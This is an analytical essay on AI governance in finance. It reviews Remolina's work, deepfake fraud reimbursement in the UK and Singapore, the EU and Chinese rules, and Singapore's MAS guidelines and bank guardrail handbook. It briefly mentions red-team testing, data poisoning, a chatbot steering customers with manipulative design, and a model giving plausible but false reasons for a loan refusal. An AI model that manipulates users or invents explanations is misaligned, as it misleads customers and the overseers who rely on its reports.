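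Remolina uses the case in her 2025 article and calls the victim a financial services firm. It was Arup, a British engineering company, which confirmed this in May 2024. The error may come from the CNN story she cites, whose headline begins "Finance worker pays out $25 million", where "finance" refers to the worker's job rather than the company's industry.

The correction makes the case a better example of her point. Neither Arup nor the fraudsters were subject to financial regulation, so no rule about how banks govern AI would have applied to them. The payment instructions were real and came from an employee with access to the accounts.

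In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into making the payment. Banks commonly have to refund payments that a customer never approved, but they can usually rely on an instruction the customer gave, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* in 2023. Remolina argues that AI has made impersonation convincing enough to fool cautious customers and even financial professionals, so regulators should reconsider how institutions and customers share the loss.

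Remolina doesn't propose a split in her article. She takes up the question in her 2025 working paper on compensation, which her Singapore Management University CV describes as a comparison and economic analysis of regulatory models.

### Who should pay?

The UK has required payment firms to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud since October 2024. According to Middleton, Kopra and French in *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics*, the sending and receiving firms share the cost of losses up to £85,000, and victims recovered £112 million in the first nine months. The scheme covers individuals and very small businesses but not international payments (Nasdaq Verafin, 2025, which still gives an earlier proposed limit of £415,000). A firm can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

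Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, instead gives banks and telecoms companies a list of duties, such as sending customers real-time alerts and blocking suspicious text messages. If the bank failed in a duty, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company didn't, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. As launched, the framework covers phishing, where a victim enters a password on a fake website and the thief then moves the money, but not payments that the victim authorised.

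| Invented case | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| A customer sends £20,000 within the country after a call in a relative's cloned voice | The two payment firms normally refund it and split the cost | Outside the framework |
| A customer types a password into a fake bank website and a thief takes £20,000 | The bank normally refunds an unauthorised payment | The bank or telecoms company pays if it failed in a duty; otherwise the customer bears the loss |
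| A large company sends £20 million after a deepfake video call | Outside the reimbursement scheme | Outside the framework |

Neither system would have helped Arup, so its case illustrates the power of deepfakes but is less useful for deciding who should compensate consumers. The cloned voice is a more relevant test, and there the UK gives much stronger protection, under a rule that isn't specific to AI. The rule applies because the customer was deceived into paying, whether the criminal used a voice model or a human impersonator.

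The two systems also give banks different incentives. Suppose a bank could prevent £3 million of its customers' losses by spending £1 million on better checks. If customers bear those losses, the bank saves nothing directly. If it must refund half, it saves £1.5 million in refunds, more than the checks cost. For phishing in Singapore, banks have a strong reason to perform their listed duties but less reason to do more, and regulators have to update the list as criminals change their methods. But customers who expect a refund may take less care, and banks may pass the cost of refunds on to everyone.

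It is too early to say whether the British scheme reduces fraud. The Payments Association (2026) puts losses at £450.7 million in 2024 and £257.5 million in the first half of 2025, which is 57% of the 2024 total. These figures don't isolate fraud that used AI or show what losses would have been without reimbursement. Yang (2025), in *Protecting financial consumers from authorized push payment fraud*, asks whether reimbursement is the best solution and suggests that payment firms could learn from how insurers manage fraud.

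Both systems also leave out the online platforms where many scams begin. In the first half of 2025, 66% of reported cases started on one, according to Financial Institutions News' *Payments Association reports on digital platform role in APP fraud*. The Payments Association wants platforms to share responsibility, which would benefit the payment firms that currently pay the refunds. But a platform can remove a fake advertisement before anyone sees it, while a bank usually can't intervene until a convinced customer is trying to pay.

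## What should regulators and firms do, according to Remolina?

In the abstract of her 2024 paper, Remolina presents a "functional approach" to the risks of generative AI in finance. In her 2025 article, she wants regulators to bring countries' rules closer together, write them specifically for finance and enforce them. She also wants them to give firms a way to assess risk that takes into account the "general and undefined purpose" of generative models.

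A bank has to rate the risk of each use of a language model, because the model can be used for hundreds of tasks, many of which nobody had thought of when the bank bought it. A model that forecasts default has only one use, so the bank can rate the model itself.

### Materiality

Remolina argues that firms need to judge the materiality of their AI systems, particularly in lending, trading and fraud detection. Materiality is how much a system's errors could matter to customers, the firm or the market. But she argues that regulators often give firms no concrete standards for measuring the risks of what a model generates.

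Suppose a bank builds two tools on the same language model. One summarises internal meetings, and the other reads loan applications and recommends a decision to a loan officer. Each handles 2,000 cases a month and gets 40 of them (2%) wrong. People who attended the meetings will catch many of the bad summaries, and most of the others will only waste some time. But the 40 bad recommendations might lead the bank to refuse loans to 15 people who should have got them, and neither they nor the bank may ever find out about the mistake.

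The two tools get the same score on an accuracy test, but a materiality assessment should lead the bank to spend far more on checking the second.

The assessment can also go out of date without any change to the software. If a loan officer starts pasting applicants' accounts into the meeting summariser, the summariser becomes a lending tool. A bank that rated it only at purchase would still list it as harmless.

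Remolina asks regulators to explain how firms should quantify and reduce these risks, including risks to financial stability, but she doesn't supply a method. Risks to financial stability are much harder for a bank to quantify, because it can count its own bad recommendations but can't see how many competitors rely on the same model.

### Who checks the firms?

Remolina objects that self-regulation may not protect people from false output, bias or systemic risk, which are hard to see from outside. She cites Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, who in 2024 criticised the EU's AI Act for relying too much on self-certification, for weak oversight and investigation, and for wide exceptions.

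Self-certification roughly means that the developer of a credit-scoring system checks it against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that it complies before the system goes on the market. No outside body has to inspect the system first, so a bank that builds its own scoring model certifies it itself.

Self-certification is weaker than an independent inspection, but it isn't quite self-regulation. Legislators wrote the duties, a supervisor can examine the system later, and fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Tax returns work similarly, since taxpayers fill them in and the authorities may check them. But the authorities can compare a return with records from employers and banks, while a supervisor has no comparable record of how a credit model treats applicants. Wachter's complaint about weak investigation therefore seems more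 serious than the complaint about self-certification.

Wachter also criticised the EU's proposed liability rules for neglecting purely financial losses from faulty AI. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A revised directive on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software but not purely financial loss, so a customer who loses savings after following a chatbot's false advice will have to rely on other law.

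Remolina also describes China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services as "a self-regulatory model". That label is hard to defend, since she writes in the same sentence that the Measures require security assessments and compliance with content rules. Seven government bodies issued the Measures, which bind companies that offer generative AI to the public. Those companies must use lawfully obtained training data, and must stop and report illegal content. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can inspect providers and order them to suspend a service.

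Perhaps Remolina meant that a company may carry out some of the assessment itself, but it still does so under a binding rule, as a developer does in the EU.

Her other, stronger criticism of the Measures is that they concentrate on public safety and politics and contain little about the particular risks in finance. They also don't apply to tools that a company uses only internally, so they normally wouldn't cover a bank's lending assistant. They would cover Ant's financial manager, Maxiaocai, because it serves the public, but checking for forbidden content doesn't establish whether a fund suits the customer.

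### Singapore's tools

Singapore has relied much more on voluntary guidance than the EU or China. In 2018 MAS issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. Such principles leave banks to work out most of the details, and a bank can agree to treat applicants fairly without knowing what to measure. MAS then launched Veritas, which turns the principles into checks for particular uses, such as whether a credit-scoring model discriminates.

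Other parts of the government were building tools for every industry. They published a governance framework in 2019 and later added self-assessment questions. The AI Verify Foundation, launched in 2023, develops software for testing AI systems. Its Project Moonshot tests language models, partly by trying to make them produce unwanted output.

Remolina points out that these tools didn't quite fit generative AI in finance. MAS designed Veritas for predictive AI. A sandbox where firms can try out generative AI with official support opened in 2024, but it was for small businesses in general, and the financial regulator didn't run it.

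She considers Project MindForge one of the first attempts at a more tailored approach. MAS formed the group in 2023 with banks and the technology companies Accenture, Google and Microsoft. The MindForge Consortium's white paper, *Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks*, sorts the risks into seven areas. The table gives one risk from each area, with an invented case.

| Area | A risk in the white paper | Invented case |
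|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | Unrepresentative training data | A chatbot gives vaguer mortgage help to people who write non-standard English |
| Ethics and impact | Design that manipulates users | A chatbot keeps steering a customer away from closing an account |
| Accountability and governance | Unclear responsibility, including that of suppliers | The bank and the model's developer blame each other for a wrong fee |
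| Transparency and explainability | Human-like behaviour that misleads users | A customer believes a human adviser has reviewed their savings |
| Legal and regulatory | No control over where a supplier processes data | A client's file goes to a country where the bank may not send it |
| Monitoring and stability | A model that has become outdated | A chatbot quotes last year's deposit rate |
| Cyber and data security | Poisoned data | An attacker plants false text in documents that the model learns from |

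The consortium covers some problems missing from Remolina's 2025 list, such as manipulative design. But it defers a detailed study of external risks, so it says little about deepfake fraud, and it doesn't list herding among the main risks. It describes its paper as a private-sector perspective, and three of its members sell AI or advice on using it.

The consortium suggests a use for language models that is relevant to the rejected borrower in Remolina's earlier work. A model could read the bank's policies and the applicant's data, then explain why the bank refused the loan. This would be valuable if the explanation were true, but if a separate scoring model made the decision, the language model could easily give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with that decision. The bank would need to give the language model the actual reasons and check that it hadn't added any.

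### Auditing people as well as models

In her 2025 paper on algorithmic audits (structured checks of AI systems), Remolina praises Singapore for moving from abstract principles to measurable standards for specific uses. She also approves of how the regulator led the work but developed the tools with industry, and of the focus on high-risk areas such as credit scoring and fraud detection.

Remolina argues that audits should also cover organisations and the people in them, because how staff use and interpret an output matters as much as the output.

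An audit of the model alone could miss a gap in refusal rates that loan officers introduce. In an invented example, a lending assistant assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups and recommends refusing 40 in each. Loan officers then overturn 20 refusals in the first group but only 5 in the second, so the bank refuses 20 people from the first group and 35 from the second.

The opposite failure is also possible, where the model is biased and officers approve nearly everything it recommends, so their review changes little. An auditor would have to check how often officers disagree with the model, how long they spend on each case and whether managers penalise them for being slow.

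Remolina admits that Singapore's approach has limits. Firms don't have to use the tools, and larger or more fragmented countries may struggle to copy the system. MAS supervises banks, insurers and securities firms, while in the United States many agencies divide that work. There are also no universally accepted standards for algorithmic audits.

Without common standards, the result of an audit can depend on which test the auditor uses. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 in another, and a lender approves exactly those people. An auditor who requires equal approval rates would fail the lender, because the rates are 80% and 60%, but one who requires an equal chance for applicants who would repay would pass it, because all of them got loans. Until a regulator chooses between these tests, a lender can hire an auditor who uses the one it would pass.

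### Can a voluntary system be the model?

Remolina's criticism of self-regulation does not fit her examples. She directs it at the EU and China, although both have binding rules, and holds up Singapore as a model, although the tools she praises there are voluntary. In the conclusion of her 2025 article, she attributes the other jurisdictions' lack of attention to finance mostly to self-regulation. But Singapore wrote guidance for finance without making it mandatory, so lack of attention to finance is a separate problem from self-regulation.

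Remolina adds in a footnote that the industry in Singapore is still expected to comply with MAS's recommendations. MAS licenses and inspects these firms, so a bank that ignores its supervisor's advice takes a risk even if it breaks no law. This is different from a technology company signing a voluntary pledge to the public.

Her case is also stronger because a regulator can't sensibly enforce "fairness" before someone has worked out how to measure it in a loan book, and volunteers can test measures without fear of a fine. On this view, Singapore's tools are a first stage that makes enforcement possible.

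But the banks that volunteer are not typical, as those that helped write the guidance were mostly large ones with data and risk teams. A small lender without such teams is probably more likely to have an untested model, and is less likely to volunteer. Banks that help write the standards may also favour ones they already meet. A borrower who thinks a model treated them unfairly gets little help from a toolkit that the lender was free to ignore.

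### MAS's 2026 guidelines

MAS has since moved beyond voluntary tools. It opened a consultation on AI risk management guidelines on 13 November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, which include generative AI and AI agents according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

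MAS expects firms to meet the guidelines' sections on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle and on staff and technical capability by 7 October 2028. The draft proposed a 12-month transition, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), so firms got up to a year more for the most demanding part.

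According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), the main expectations are that firms should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks from development to retirement, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) explains that the board and senior management are responsible for oversight, including how much AI risk the firm will accept.

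The guidelines meet Remolina's demand for finance-specific treatment and provide much of a method for assessing materiality. In the draft, MAS told firms to consider an AI system's impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. The assessed materiality affects the controls and, according to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*, would determine how explainable a system needs to be. In the earlier illustration, the lending assistant would rate higher than the meeting summariser on impact, and on reliance too if officers rarely questioned it.

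This framework still relies on judgement and doesn't set the quantified standard Remolina asked for, so two banks could rate the same lending assistant differently. The firm also makes the first assessment itself, much as a developer does under the EU Act.

MAS's guidelines have more force than Veritas but less than a binding rule. Breaching them is not an offence and doesn't bring a fine, but MAS may consider a firm's compliance when it assesses how risky the firm is. A bank with poor AI controls could therefore face closer supervision.

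The guidelines do little for harmonisation, since they are one country's rules. Sanganeria (2026), in *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, notes that the draft allowed local branches and subsidiaries of foreign groups to use their parent's framework. This saves a global bank from writing a second set of procedures, but it doesn't bring its home country's rules closer to Singapore's.

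MAS's final guidelines partly address Remolina's concern about suppliers. They hold a firm accountable for the AI in its services even if a third party developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). But this provision gives MAS no direct power over suppliers and doesn't address fraud by outsiders.

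AI agents may need further guidance, and Tan reports that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what would be useful. Many firms will probably be using agents by then, so the detailed guidance could come after they have deployed them.

### What Singapore's banks advise

Two practical guides came out while MAS was still considering responses to its draft. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms developed the first, a toolkit from the second phase of MindForge, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). It covers predictive, generative and agentic AI, and includes case studies from the firms. Four days later, on 24 March 2026, Singapore's banking association published a handbook specifically on generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

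The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) draws on more than thirty uses of generative AI at member banks. In it, "guardrail" means any process or technical control, including staff training. The nine types range from fairly cheap ones, such as filters and structured instructions, to much more expensive ones, such as retraining the model.

A bank should begin by sorting its uses of AI by risk. It should also keep an inventory of every AI system, with its data sources and intended uses, and use external tools to check compliance. With the inventory, someone could catch the meeting summariser that had turned into a lending tool by comparing its intended use with how employees were using it.

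Simple, internal, low-risk uses need only light controls. For the meeting summariser, that might mean telling the model to use only the transcript, training staff to expect mistakes and giving them a way to report errors. Uses that are complex, face customers or carry serious business risk may need every available control. For the lending assistant, a bank could use a second model to compare each recommendation with the application, deliberately try to make the system fail, and have a loan officer review the file before seeing the model's recommendation.

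A bank that classified its systems only by whether customers talk to them would put a lending assistant used by loan officers in the same class as the meeting summariser, because both are internal tools. Asking about business risk might not correct this, because wrongly refusing the 15 people in the earlier illustration cost the bank only some interest, though one of them may have lost a house. Remolina's idea of materiality works better here if it counts harm to customers separately from harm to the bank.

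The association is unusually firm that a bank shouldn't go ahead with a use it can't afford to run responsibly. For example, if the lending assistant would save S$300,000 a year but proper review and testing would cost S$400,000, the bank should drop the project rather than the testing.

However, the association mostly leaves out the models' training data and explainability, which it considers beyond banks' current control. These are two of the main sources of the unfairness and opacity that Remolina describes. MAS will nevertheless hold banks accountable for models they buy. A bank that can't see a supplier's training data can still test the outputs, demand more information before signing the contract, or avoid using the model for lending decisions.
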